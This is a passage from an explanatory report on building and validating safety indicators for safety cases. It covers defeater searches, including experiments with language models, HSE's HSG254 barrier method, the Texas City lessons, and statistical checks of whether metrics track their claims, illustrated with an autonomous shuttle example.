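| Evidence | What could stop this result from describing the shuttles now in use? | The workshop fits a different type of brake pad from the one in the brake tests | Parts listed in maintenance records |
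| Inference step | If everything beneath it is true, what could still make the conclusion false? | Someone steps out from behind a parked van, 4 metres ahead | Distance at which the shuttle first detects each person |

The question about inference steps is the hardest to answer and often the most useful. The shuttle's detection claim covers people who come within 12 metres, but doesn't specify how soon the shuttle must detect them. If a person steps out from behind a van and is 4 metres away when they first come into the cameras' view, the shuttle can detect them and stop within 6 metres, which satisfies both the detection claim and the stopping claim, and still hit them.

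Asking this question also exposes assumptions that nobody wrote down. The shuttle's argument works only if the cameras have a clear view of people at 12 metres, which the outline of the safety case doesn't mention. Once the van example has revealed this assumption, the developer should add it to the case and ask the question for assumptions about it. That question is easy to answer here because the shuttle can log the distance at which it first detects each person, and the operator could then count how often that distance is less than 10 metres.

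Assumptions deserve particular attention because an indicator may be the only check they get. The tests that support a claim might reveal before release that it is false, but nothing in the safety case would reveal a false assumption.

A defeater can lead to an indicator only if it involves something observable. "The argument is circular," for example, is a serious defeater, but no measurement on the road will confirm or refute it, so the developer has to repair the argument itself.

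### A checklist and a template

Answering these questions depends on the experience and imagination of whoever is asking. Researchers have therefore tried to collect defeaters that others can reuse. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched two decades of literature for safety arguments with published defeaters. Two of the researchers independently labelled each defeater, and the group then agreed on seven categories:

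- logical fallacies, such as a circular argument;
- problems in the operating context, such as faults, human error or unexpected weather;
- weak or outdated evidence;
- missing, wrong or outdated requirements;
- structural flaws, such as a lack of backup equipment;
- deliberate attacks;
- uncertainty, including risks that nobody has identified.

Their examples come mostly from small drones. For a claim that the battery will last for the mission, the contextual defeaters include "unless the wind is stronger than anticipated" and "unless the pilot miscalculates the time of the mission". Another is that interference stops the battery level from reaching the ground station. A team that thinks only about the aircraft could easily overlook that defeater, which concerns the monitoring itself.

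Some categories are more useful than others for choosing indicators. Those on context and evidence lead directly to things an operator can measure, such as wind speed, configuration errors or a change in operating conditions since the tests. Logical fallacies lead to corrections in the argument rather than to indicators. The category for unidentified risks is empty because listing a risk identifies it.

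The evidence behind the taxonomy is limited. Gohar and colleagues found only six suitable safety arguments, in ten papers, because companies rarely publish their safety cases. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, that they haven't tested the taxonomy with users, and that a fixed list may discourage analysts from thinking of anything new. A team can reduce this last risk by asking its own questions first, then using the list to look for gaps.

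*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) covers what to record once someone has found a defeater. The team reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters well, and turned these into a one-page template with headings for what, why, who, when, where and how. The fields that matter for monitoring include the event that activates the defeater, how often it occurs, the phase of the system's life in which it matters, how the team responsible monitors or mitigates the defeater, and what risk remains afterwards.

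One of their completed cards concerns a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radar, cameras and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. When the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon, triggers the problem, which appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. The cause is a gap in the argument, which relies on several sensors as a safeguard but does not account for related errors among badly calibrated ones.

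This is almost enough to define an indicator, for example the share of flights in which the drone switches repeatedly between "avoid" and "ignore". But under "Monitoring & Mitigation" the card lists only a mitigation, limiting the camera's angle so that it doesn't point too close to the sun. The template has no separate fields for a metric or a threshold, so a team can fill in a card completely without deciding what to measure. Teams that use the cards to plan monitoring should add both fields.

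Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many minor defeaters and leaves out the serious ones so that the case looks robust. A neat template can make such omissions easier to hide. They have published twelve more cards for other systems, but haven't yet studied how practitioners use them.

### Asking language models for defeaters

Language models can list many possible defeaters within seconds. Researchers first tested the quality of these lists with models that are now old. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, one claim at a time and asked it to act as a safety analyst. The claims came from two safety cases for which human analysts had already written defeaters. One covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams,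 and the other covered a drone's battery.

The model fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five feasible defeaters for the battery that the analysts hadn't thought of, including birds that attack the drone and force it to keep dodging.

The 17 defeaters that the model missed are more informative than the ones it found. The model struggled when a defeater challenged an unstated assumption behind a claim. For example, one claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it, but the model treated it as the right signal to watch. Human authors also tend to overlook unwritten assumptions, so in this experiment the model was weakest where a safety team most needs help.

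A defeater that matches a known one is not necessarily worth an engineer's time. Diemert reports that in another experiment from 2024, by Viger and colleagues, people judged about 25% of the model's defeaters useful. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) re-examines the 171 defeaters from that experiment, which concerned the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each one from 0 to 2 on how well it described the flaw, the part of the case it affected and the reason it mattered.

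The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues found values of Cohen's kappa from -0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the experts scored the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, they agreed on 42 out of 75, about as many as chance would produce. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81, but they were only judging whether the model's defeaters matched known ones. Judging whether a doubt is a good one is much harder, and any figure for the share of useful defeaters depends heavily on who is judging.

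Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' labels. But they trained it on defeaters the experts agreed on, so the result is weak evidence that it can settle the disputed ones.

For monitoring, the score for identifying the affected part of the case matters most, because an indicator has to attach to a particular claim. One of the cruise control defeaters was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system. It got full marks for its reason but zero for identifying the affected part, because it didn't refer to a specific claim. An engineer would have to work out which claim it threatened before choosing a metric.

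All of these experiments generated defeaters with models available in 2024 or earlier. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the results probably understate what a current model can find. They don't show whether current models are better at finding problems with unwritten assumptions. A team can test this with little effort by removing a known assumption from one of its own safety cases and checking whether the model identifies the gap.

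An unfounded defeater suggested by a model does limited harm because, as Diemert observes, someone has to argue against every defeater anyway and will discard the unfounded ones in the process. Asking a model for doubts is therefore safer than asking it to write the safety case. The greater danger is that the team treats the model's list as complete. Diemert believes that much of the value of a safety case comes from the experts' own effort in preparing it, and warns that automation could undermine this.

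Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's objection that many of these "defeaters" are just hazards or failure conditions, not flaws in the reasoning. An ordinary hazard analysis should find "the battery comes loose in flight," for example. The distinction matters less when choosing indicators, because an operator can monitor for loose batteries either way. But if a team finds basic hazards by searching for defeaters, its hazard analysis was probably inadequate, and a general search for defeaters doesn't replace hazard analysis.

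### What the search can miss

Any method that starts by listing challenges will miss the ones nobody thinks of. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask engineers to consider foreseeable events. If nobody on the shuttle team thinks of scooters, nobody writes the challenge about walking pace, and the operator doesn't measure how fast people approach.

A broad challenge gives some protection against this. "The shuttle comes too close to people" doesn't mention a cause, so an indicator based on close passes will respond to scooters, runners, worn brakes or anything else that has the same effect. *Defeater Cards* rightly criticises published defeaters that amount to "unless it doesn't work" for giving no help in finding a cause or an early warning. But each important claim should have one broad challenge as well as several specific ones. The specific ones warn earlier, while the broad one catches causes that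 nobody predicted, though only once their effects begin to appear.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also allow for unanticipated problems. One row of their table covers incidents reported by the vehicle's operators, and its threshold is any object detection incident that may be hazardous. They also expect the operator to review the safety case periodically to see whether it needs more monitors.

They present the method as a way to justify that a set of monitors is sufficient, because each monitor has an explicit link to a claim. The links explain why each monitor is included, but they can't show whether any are missing, since a table of well-justified monitors looks the same whether or not the argument needs more.

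There is also little evidence yet of how well the method works in practice. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated it on one simplified example of their own. They planned case studies by independent engineers, and observation of real systems to see whether the resulting monitors are effective. The method could also be hard to apply to large safety cases. The cruise control case that Rohlinger and colleagues used has 317 elements, and the collider case has 506. If engineers wrote only two challenges for each element of the collider case, they would have more than 1,000 to assess, and many would need the same measurement.

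## Starting from safety barriers: the HSG254 dual-assurance method

A search for defeaters needs a written argument, but a chemical plant can run for decades without one. HSE's 2006 guide, HSG254, starts from the controls that a site already relies on to prevent major accidents. For each important control, the site sets both leading and lagging indicators, which HSE calls dual assurance.

The guide followed an investigation into major incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland between 29 May and 10 June 2000. After the report came out in 2003, HSE and the Chemical Industries Association worked out how companies could monitor their controls against such incidents. HSE still offers the guide as a free download.

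The method uses a model of accidents from a 1997 book by the psychologist James Reason. Each control is a barrier with holes in it, like a slice of Swiss cheese. Holes open when equipment wears out, trained staff leave or people stop following a procedure. A major accident happens when holes in several barriers line up and let the hazard through. HSE adds that a serious failing in one critical barrier can be enough. For a similar reason, *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015), from the industry-funded IChemE Safety Centre, replaces the slices with a chain, which breaks if one link does.

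In Reason's model, a hole in one barrier usually has no visible effect because the other barriers still stop the hazard, so the site has to look for holes in each barrier separately. HSE calls such a barrier a risk control system, meaning a part of the management system that deals with one risk or activity. Examples are inspection and maintenance, staff competence, and permits to work (written authorisations for dangerous jobs).

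### From scenarios to indicators

HSE sets out six steps:

1. Appoint someone to lead the work, and involve senior managers.
2. Decide what the indicators will cover by asking what can go wrong, where and why.
3. Identify the risk control systems, state the outcome each must deliver, and set a lagging indicator on that outcome.
4. Find the critical elements of each system, and set leading indicators with tolerances on them.
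5. Collect the data and report it to managers.
6. Review the controls, the indicators and the tolerances.

Steps 2 to 4 produce the indicators, and the guide illustrates them with a business that stores liquid chemicals. The site has two groups of 80 tanks. Ships deliver petrol, methanol, sulphuric acid and other liquids to a jetty, pipelines carry them across a field and a small public road, and customers' drivers fill their own road tankers.

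In step 2, the company lists scenarios, such as a tank leaking, a fire at the dockside or an explosion in a road tanker. It then lists their immediate causes, of which this site has seven: wear, corrosion, damage, wrong pressure, fire or explosion, overfilling, and accidental releases such as a valve left open.

In step 3, the company matches its controls to these causes. Staff competence helps to prevent all seven, and inspection and maintenance helps to prevent five. The company then describes the outcome each control should achieve. This can be difficult when a control has existed for years, so HSE suggests asking what would happen without it. The lagging indicator shows whether the control achieves the intended outcome. HSE recommends counting failures, because success should be normal and managers would receive too many reports of it.

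In step 4, the company looks for the tasks that people must get right every time, the activities they carry out most often and the parts of the control that deteriorate. Each leading indicator needs a tolerance, a threshold at which someone must tell senior managers about the problem. The management team sets the tolerance, since the person responsible for an activity shouldn't decide how much slippage is acceptable.

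HSE wants only a few indicators, because busy managers lose interest in a long list. The storage site has nine lagging and 15 leading indicators across nine risk control systems. A tenth system, the earth bonding that prevents sparks from static electricity, has no indicators of its own because maintenance staff already check it.

### Inspection and maintenance at the storage site

For inspection and maintenance, HSE considers five outcomes and keeps one: no unexpected leaks caused by the failure of a hose, coupling, pump, valve, flange, pipe, tank or instrument. The lagging indicator is the number of such leaks. HSE drops the number of fires caused by faulty electrical equipment as an indicator because these fires should be so rare that counting them would reveal little.

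The critical elements include inspecting equipment on time and repairing faults promptly and to the design standard. HSE chooses two leading indicators:

- the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when someone inspects or tests it;
- the percentage of identified repairs that staff complete on time.

HSE chooses an indicator of equipment condition over the more familiar percentage of inspections done on schedule, because condition is closer to the outcome and staff must complete the inspections anyway to report it. This reasoning holds only if uninspected items count as failures. If the crew inspects 40 of 100 hoses and all 40 pass, the pass rate among inspected hoses is 100%, even though the crew has not checked the other 60.

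The worked example gives no tolerances, so suppose the managers require staff to complete 95% of repairs on time. In one month, staff finish 54 of the 60 repairs that fall due on time, which is 90%. The person who compiles the data alerts the managers, who have to find out whether the cause is a shortage of parts, too few fitters or something else.

The lagging indicator doesn't need such a percentage, because HSE wants an investigation every time a control fails to deliver its outcome. If even one hose leaks, the company should therefore ask why the maintenance system missed it and whether other hoses have the same fault.

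### When the two indicators disagree

If the leading indicators are on target and closely linked to the control but the lagging indicator is poor, HSE concludes that the control probably doesn't work, which it calls "doing the wrong thing". At the storage site, staff might complete every repair on time while hoses still burst. Perhaps the inspection can't reveal damage inside the hose wall, in which case more inspections of the same kind would not help.

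The work may also be of poor quality. In *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*, Travers, Beckett and Carter of HSE (2008) describe how a company might first measure the share of staff who have attended training. Attendance doesn't show that staff understood the training, so the company could then measure the share who do the task safely when observed.

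In the opposite case, the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory. According to HSE, the leading indicators are then probably too far removed from what prevents the accident. For example, a site might measure how many people have completed induction training when safety depends on their competence at one particular task.

This explanation is plausible, but managers should rule out luck first. Suppose that late repairs raise the average number of leaks from one a year to three. The site still has a 47% chance of having no leaks in any given quarter, so one quarter without leaks is poor evidence that late repairs are harmless. Neglected equipment may also take months to fail, or staff may not be reporting small leaks. If managers drop the leading indicator now, they may discard a correct warning.

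The indicators can also mislead when they agree. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends extra checks when leading indicators look very good, because people may be tempted to manipulate them. *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012), written for the Dutch government, suggests that a company whose indicators are always on target, or that never has an incident, should look for new indicators and tolerances.

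### Turning an outcome into a claim

HSE's method suits people who run a plant because they know their controls, and HSE has found that most of the necessary data already exist in maintenance or quality records. The method doesn't require anyone to write or maintain an argument that the controls together make the site safe enough.

This method leaves some of the reasons for believing the site is safe unmonitored, because they don't belong to any control. The business-park shuttle's barriers, for example, would include detection, braking, maintenance and staff training. Each could deliver its outcome perfectly while people on scooters make the shuttle unsafe, because the assumption that people walk isn't part of any barrier. Travers accepts a similar limit in *The Implementation of Effective Key Performance Indicators for Major Hazard Enterprises*, testimony for a 2012 hearing in the United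 States, saying that indicators can't predict a major accident that is missing from the company's risk assessment and for which it has no controls.

Mazri (2024) points out in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* that separate indicators for each control also miss how the controls affect one another. Suppose an alarm and an operator both guard against overfilling a tank. If the operator comes to trust the alarm and stops watching the level, the site has lost its backup, even though the alarm still passes every test and the operator's training is up to date.

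The barrier method can reveal gaps in a safety case. The shuttle's brake tests show how well its brakes worked on the day of the test, but the brakes stay that good only if somebody maintains them. The outline of the safety case doesn't mention maintenance, and listing the controls would quickly expose this omission.

It therefore makes sense to use both starting points, which means translating the results of the barrier method into the terms of a safety case. For the storage site, the translation could look like this:

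| In HSE's method | In a safety case | Wording for the storage site |
|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome | Claim | Equipment failures cause no more than two leaks a year |
| Lagging indicator | Indicator on that claim | Leaks from equipment failure in the past 12 months; threshold: more than two |
| Critical element | Supporting claim | Staff repair faults before they cause a leak |
| Leading indicator and tolerance | Indicator on the supporting claim | Repairs completed on time; threshold: below 95% |
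| No equivalent | Assumption | Inspections reveal every kind of damage that can cause a leak |

The outcome "no unexpected leaks" needs rewording before it can serve as a claim in the safety case. It is a good aim for a maintenance team, but a single leak would make it false as a claim about the coming years, and the company probably couldn't support it with evidence. The claim needs a number of leaks that the company can defend, a period, and a link to a higher claim, such as that the risk of a major fire is acceptable. The company should still investigate every leak, including those the claim allows.

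The last row takes the most thought because the barrier method does not include it. The company has to write down why prompt repairs should keep leaks rare, then ask what could defeat that reasoning. If staff complete all repairs on time and the site still has five leaks, the inference from the supporting claim to the main claim has failed. HSE's "doing the wrong thing" is therefore often evidence of an undercutting defeater. A language model developer could translate its safeguards in the same way, since refusal training and misuse classifiers are also barriers.

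### Texas City and the Baker panel

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 drew wide attention to indicators of this kind. It killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker. BP set up the panel on the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), and it reported in January 2007.

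The panel found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge the safety of its refining processes. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and similar hazards, so a low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Hopkins (2009) notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that the injury rate at Texas City before the accident was a third of the industry average. The refinery's count of leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP collected this figure, but nobody's pay depended on it. For most of the workforce, cost-cutting counted for 50% of the bonus and safety, measured by injuries, for 10%.

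The panel recommended that BP adopt an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety. Travers and colleagues report that the panel also referred BP to guidance from bodies such as HSE. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* records a broader recommendation for an industry standard with leading and lagging indicators, both for national public reporting and for individual plants. The American Petroleum Institute published such a standard in 2010.

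The main lesson from Texas City for a safety case is that an indicator needs a threshold at which somebody is responsible for acting. The refinery had no such threshold, although it already had a relevant lagging metric with hundreds of events a year, enough to show a trend.

### Is the split between leading and lagging useful?

Hopkins, a sociologist, argues that BP's mistake was relying on indicators of the wrong hazard. The Baker panel instead criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but the panel's own most important proposal was a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

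Hopkins also finds that HSE's guide sorts indicators in three inconsistent ways. His example is a set of safety alarms:

| What the indicator measures | By HSE's definition | In most of HSE's examples | If inputs lead and outcomes lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Neither | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

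The middle row is hard to classify. A failed test is a leading indicator under HSE's definition because it is the result of a routine check. But it also shows that the alarm would not have worked in an emergency, and HSE's worked example counts failures "either in use or during testing" in one lagging indicator.

Hopkins considers the labels unimportant. He prefers to measure failures in use wherever they happen often enough to give a rate, and earlier events only when they don't. The choice therefore depends on scale. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year to show a trend, while a single site may go years without one and has to count something more frequent, such as leaks.

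He also prefers counting failures because people can improve a count of activities without improving safety. If managers judge a site by how many people it trains, the site can shorten the course and train more people without lying. Understating the number of failed valves requires some dishonesty. Travers (2025), in *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries*, similarly warns that targets can lead people to manipulate data to appear successful.

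*Safety Science* published replies to Hopkins in a 2009 special issue. As Mazri summarises them, some contributors defended the split between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant, and others wanted to move on to questions such as whether indicators help an organisation learn. In his answer, Hopkins distinguished two meanings of the terms. In HSE's relative meaning, an indicator leads or lags a particular barrier. In the absolute meaning, everything before a leak is leading and everything after it is lagging. If a hose bursts and a second valve isolates it, the burst is a lagging indicator for the maintenance system but, in the absolute sense, may still be a leading indicator for the accident.

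Mazri goes further than Hopkins and calls the split between leading and lagging indicators unsound as a classification, because people draw the line at different points. But he credits HSE with making the two much easier to link. It takes one or two steps to connect an overdue repair to a leaking hose, but a long chain of events to connect it to a rare explosion.

Regulators have mostly responded by playing down the labels. Travers and colleagues advise companies not to worry much about which category an indicator belongs to if it gives early and useful information about a control. Whewell, who gave an offshore regulator's view at the 2012 hearing, thinks the argument over labels often diverts attention from how indicators could improve performance.

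That advice is sound for choosing indicators, but developers can't ignore the labels where a standard uses them. UL 4600, for example, rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. Developers can avoid most of the confusion by stating what each indicator measures (work done, faults found in tests or failures in use) and which claim it bears on.

### What companies have found

HSE's *Case study* (2011) describes how Scottish Power, an electricity company, followed the guide and identified 90 hazards, 42 risk control systems and 88 leading indicators. This was too much for managers to take in, so the company grouped the systems under eight headings on a dashboard. Its lagging indicators all came from incidents and near misses, which it traced back to the control that had failed.

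The search for indicators exposed gaps. For instance, managers knew alarms were important but found they couldn't measure how well the company managed them. A director who had expected no red warnings on the dashboard came to accept them, as long as somebody was fixing the problem and the trend was improving.

Scottish Power reported 22% higher plant availability, 25% fewer forced outages and 20% lower operating and maintenance costs. The company was also replacing software, reorganising maintenance and assessing staff competence, so it is unclear how much the indicators contributed. Because these are business results, they also don't show whether the risk of a major accident fell.

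Other companies report similar discoveries. *Process Safety Performance Indicators* (Webb, 2008) describes how the plastics manufacturer Basell began developing indicators in 2003 to engage its senior managers. Basell asked staff what made them uncomfortable about process safety, and anyone who named a weakness had to give an example from experience. After Texas City, BP found that its plants were producing more alarms than it expected. Travers and colleagues describe the early feedback from companies as very positive but informal, and attribute much of the benefit to the process of developing the indicators.

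There is much less research on whether indicators prevent accidents. Bellamy and Sol cite a 2007 review by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, which found suggestions but no concrete evidence that indicators improve safety. They also cite a 2010 study of offshore oil and gas installations by Vinnem and colleagues, which found no significant correlation between how barriers performed in tests and the number of hydrocarbon leaks.

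The offshore result is less damaging than it looks because the barriers included fire detectors and emergency shutdown valves, which mainly limit the harm after a leak has started. A platform with excellent fire detectors can leak as often as one with poor ones, so leaks are the wrong outcome for judging those tests. A better outcome for the detector tests would be how often the detectors missed a real fire, but fires are so rare that a single platform might take decades to have enough for the comparison.

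## Testing whether a metric tracks its claim

The offshore study compared fire detector tests with leak counts, but even perfect detectors don't prevent leaks. A single indicator can have the same mismatch. It may have a metric, a threshold and a claim, as UL 4600 requires, while the metric responds to something other than what would make the claim false. Engineers therefore have to test the link between metric and claim before they rely on the indicator, and again when field results come in.

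### What a satisfied indicator shows

Unless it occurs by chance in a small sample, a violation of the indicator should mean that the claim is false. A satisfied indicator doesn't show that the claim is true because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, it covers only some of the ways the claim can fail.

Suppose the business-park shuttle saves a video clip whenever its cameras detect movement, and staff review the clips for people the shuttle failed to recognise. Someone standing still doesn't trigger a clip. The shuttle encounters 10,000 people a month, and then its software changes.

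| | People met | Missed before the update | Missed after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, clip saved | 9,500 | 8 | 8 |
| Standing still, no clip | 500 | 2 | 40 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 48 |

The reviewers find eight misses among 9,500 people in both months, or 0.84 per 1,000, which is within the threshold of one. But the real rate has risen from 1.0 to 4.8 per 1,000, so the detection claim is now false.

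A satisfied indicator supports a claim more strongly the more likely a violation would have been if the claim were false. Suppose staff review 200 random encounters and find no misses. A shuttle that misses one person in 1,000 has an 82% chance of this result, and a shuttle that misses three in 1,000 has a 55% chance, so the result is only 1.5 times as likely with the better shuttle. Reviewing more encounters would strengthen the evidence. But if the clips leave out people who stand still, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the shuttle detects those people, however many clips staff review.

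### Checking the link

The first check is whether the metric measures the quantity in the claim or a stand-in for it. Herd and Heinemann's cone detector found 95.7% of the cones in testing, but their indicator counts a frame as a violation only if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. Software that found only 60% of the nearby cones in every frame would never cause a violation. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning in real use.

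Stand-in metrics are often unavoidable, but some are too remote from the claim to be useful, as BP's injury rate was at Texas City. A developer that has to use one should state its connection to the claim as an assumption in the safety case, such as "the shuttle brakes hard when it detects someone late". Engineers can then look for defeaters of that assumption as they would for any other.

A metric's denominator should be the exposure that the claim is about. The detection claim concerns people the shuttle meets, so its metric should be misses per person met, not per kilometre. In August, when half the staff are on holiday, the shuttle drives just as far but meets half as many people, so its misses per kilometre fall by half even though detection hasn't improved. Herd and Heinemann's monitor has a similar flaw, because it counts a frame with no cones as a success. By their formula, ten empty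 frames produce a belief of 0.83 that the indicator holds. If one of the ten contains cones and the software misses them all, the belief is still 0.75. Counting only the frames that contain cones would fix this.

Engineers also need to know whether the measuring system can detect the failure. Herd and Heinemann could count missed cones because their simulator gave them the position of every cone, but engineers don't have this information for a real road.

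Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows that a monitor can mislead when it is checked only against the driving software's own picture of the road. Two driving programs steered a simulated car, and a monitor looked for hazards in their combined picture. On the first route, the monitor flagged all ten occasions in that picture when another vehicle followed too closely. But when Selva Kumar watched the simulation itself, there were only six such occasions, so at least four of the warnings were false. The driving software had mistaken stationary objects on the pavement, such as dustbins, for moving ones.

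One way to test a measuring system is to give it known failures. The shuttle's operator could slip 50 old clips of confirmed misses into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers spot 40, they overlook about one miss in five, and the true number of misses in the clips is about 25% higher than they report. This test doesn't reveal misses the shuttle saved no clip of. To find those, the operator needs a separate record of who was there, for example from a fixed camera on a lamp post.

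The metric must also change early enough for staff to respond. Suppose the shuttle's miss rate rises to three in 1,000 encounters, and staff review 20 random encounters a day and raise the alarm at the third miss they find. They will take 50 days on average to raise it. If the shuttle meets 330 people a day, it will miss about 50 people in that time. Reviewing 200 encounters a day would cut the delay to five days and the misses to about five. Ratiu and colleagues list late warning as a general weakness of leading indicators, since nobody can guarantee that a warning will leave enough time to respond before a loss.

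The final check is whether anything besides the claim's truth could change the metric. One of Selva Kumar's two driving programs couldn't detect objects behind the car, so the programs disagreed about how many objects were nearby whenever another vehicle was following, even if both were working as designed. An operator who treated every disagreement as a detection fault would waste a lot of time.

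Influences that make a metric look better are more dangerous than those that make it look worse. Safety+Health's *NSC Thought Leadership* describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that American states with low rates of non-fatal injury often had high death rates. The article attributes this to reporting, since better reporting of injuries often reflects a stronger safety culture. If so, a fall in reported injuries could mean that people are getting hurt less often or that they are reporting injuries less often. Deaths are much harder to leave unreported, so comparing the two rates can help show which has happened.

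### Failures hidden by backup equipment

Backup equipment can hide a lot of risk. In Koopman's example on Safe Autonomy, a car has two computers that back each other up, and one of them fails every ten minutes instead of once a year.

Suppose a failed computer takes one minute to restart, the car runs all year, and the two computers fail independently. The car loses both when one fails while the other is restarting. If one fails *a* times a year and the other *b* times, and a restart takes a fraction *t* of a year, the car loses both about 2*abt* times a year.

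- As assumed, *a* and *b* are both 1 and *t* is 1/525,600, so the car loses both computers about once in 263,000 years.
- In reality, *a* is 52,560, so the car loses both about once in five years.

In a fleet of 1,000 cars with this fault, about 200 a year would lose both computers, whereas the safety case predicted one such event in 263 years.

The number of journeys completed without losing both computers is a poor metric for detecting a fault that makes the computers restart. It measures what matters to the passengers, but a single car will probably have a perfect record for its first year. Counting each computer's restarts reveals the fault within an hour. The restart count has to be attached to the claim about how often one computer fails, which is lower in the argument than the claim that the car always has a working computer.

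This count still doesn't test the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If a voltage drop restarts both computers together, each may fail only once a year, as assumed, but the car loses both every time. The operator should also record how often the restarts overlap.

Koopman also suggests logging each time two sensors outvote a third. An operator can use that log to estimate how often the majority misses someone.

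Suppose a vehicle with a camera, a radar and a lidar meets 100,000 people. The camera misses 1% of the people that the radar and lidar both detect, and the same calculation gives 1% for each of the other two sensors. If the sensors miss people independently, each pair misses the same person once in 10,000 times. There are three pairs, so the majority vote misses about 30 of the 100,000 people, or 0.3 per 1,000.

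The estimate assumes that the sensors err independently, and the log can't fully test that assumption. If the camera and radar both miss a person whom the lidar detects, the log shows the lidar as outvoted, just as it would for a false alarm. Someone has to review a sample of these lone detections to find out how many were real people. If there are many more than 30 in 100,000, the sensors tend to miss the same people.

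The log also records nothing when all three sensors miss someone together. Suppose this happens to another two people in every 1,000, perhaps because they are crouching behind a low hedge. The three miss rates in the log stay at 1% and the estimate at 0.3 per 1,000, but the true rate is 2.3 per 1,000. In one of Selva Kumar's simulations, both driving programs missed the same bicycle, and only the simulator's record showed that it was there.

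### Comparing a leading indicator with later outcomes

Checks on paper can't show whether a leading indicator predicts anything. UL 4600 therefore highly recommends that developers compare leading metrics with lagging results and re-calibrate them. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) describes two principles that earlier researchers proposed for deciding whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated.

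The principle about causes can rule out a metric before anyone collects data. Hard braking may be a reasonable warning of late detection, because a shuttle that detects someone late has to brake hard. It's a poor warning of missed pedestrians, because a shuttle doesn't brake for someone it never detects. If an update made the shuttle miss more people, hard braking might become rarer. Bellamy and Sol note similar doubts in the chemical industry, where critics question whether near misses and small leaks have the same causes as major accidents.

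To test the correlation, the developer should write down the prediction before the outcomes occur. Forest, in *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance*, proposes using the standard chi-square test, which checks whether two things occur together more often than chance would explain. He applies it to near misses and to activations of emergency shutdown systems and pressure relief devices.

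Suppose an operator runs 12 shuttles for ten months and records whether each month with a lot of hard braking was followed by a month with a close pass.

| Hard braking this month | Close pass next month | No close pass next month | Share with a close pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (30 shuttle-months) | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Low (90 shuttle-months) | 9 | 81 | 10% |

If the months were independent, chance would produce a chi-square value of at least 14 less than once in 1,000 times. The metric therefore has some predictive value. But nine of the 21 months with a close pass (43%) followed a low reading, so an operator who relied on hard braking alone would have had no warning of them.

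A test of whether hard braking predicts close passes can give a misleading result if the same few shuttles, perhaps those on the busiest route, have more of both every month. Last month's close passes might then predict next month's just as well, and hard braking would add nothing as a leading indicator. The developer should check whether hard braking improves on that simpler prediction.

Acting on warnings can also make a useful indicator look useless. If mechanics inspect a shuttle whenever hard braking increases and fix what they find, fewer close passes will follow, and hard braking will seem a poor predictor of them. The operator should record these interventions and analyse the months after them separately. If the risk is low enough, it can also collect the metric for a trial period before anyone acts on it.

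### What studies of leading indicators have found

Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested hard braking on a much larger scale. They measured it from the wheel speeds of cars using Google's Android Auto for navigation, then compared its rate on each stretch of road with ten years of police-reported crashes. The data covered about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking is useful partly because it is common; it occurred on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did.

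Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers allowed for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. The association was much stronger in Virginia, where the regression coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. In California, a ramp on the segment is associated with about 3.5 times as many crashes, so the presence of a ramp is a better guide to crash risk than a modest difference in braking. An operator who calibrated the indicator in one state and used it in the other would badly misjudge how crash risk changes with braking.

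The study also doesn't show that hard braking precedes crashes, because the braking data are from September 2025 and the crashes are from earlier years. It shows only an association between the two across places. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result to factors that stay fairly stable over time, such as road layout and local driving habits. A test of prediction would compare the 2025 braking data with crashes in 2026 and later.

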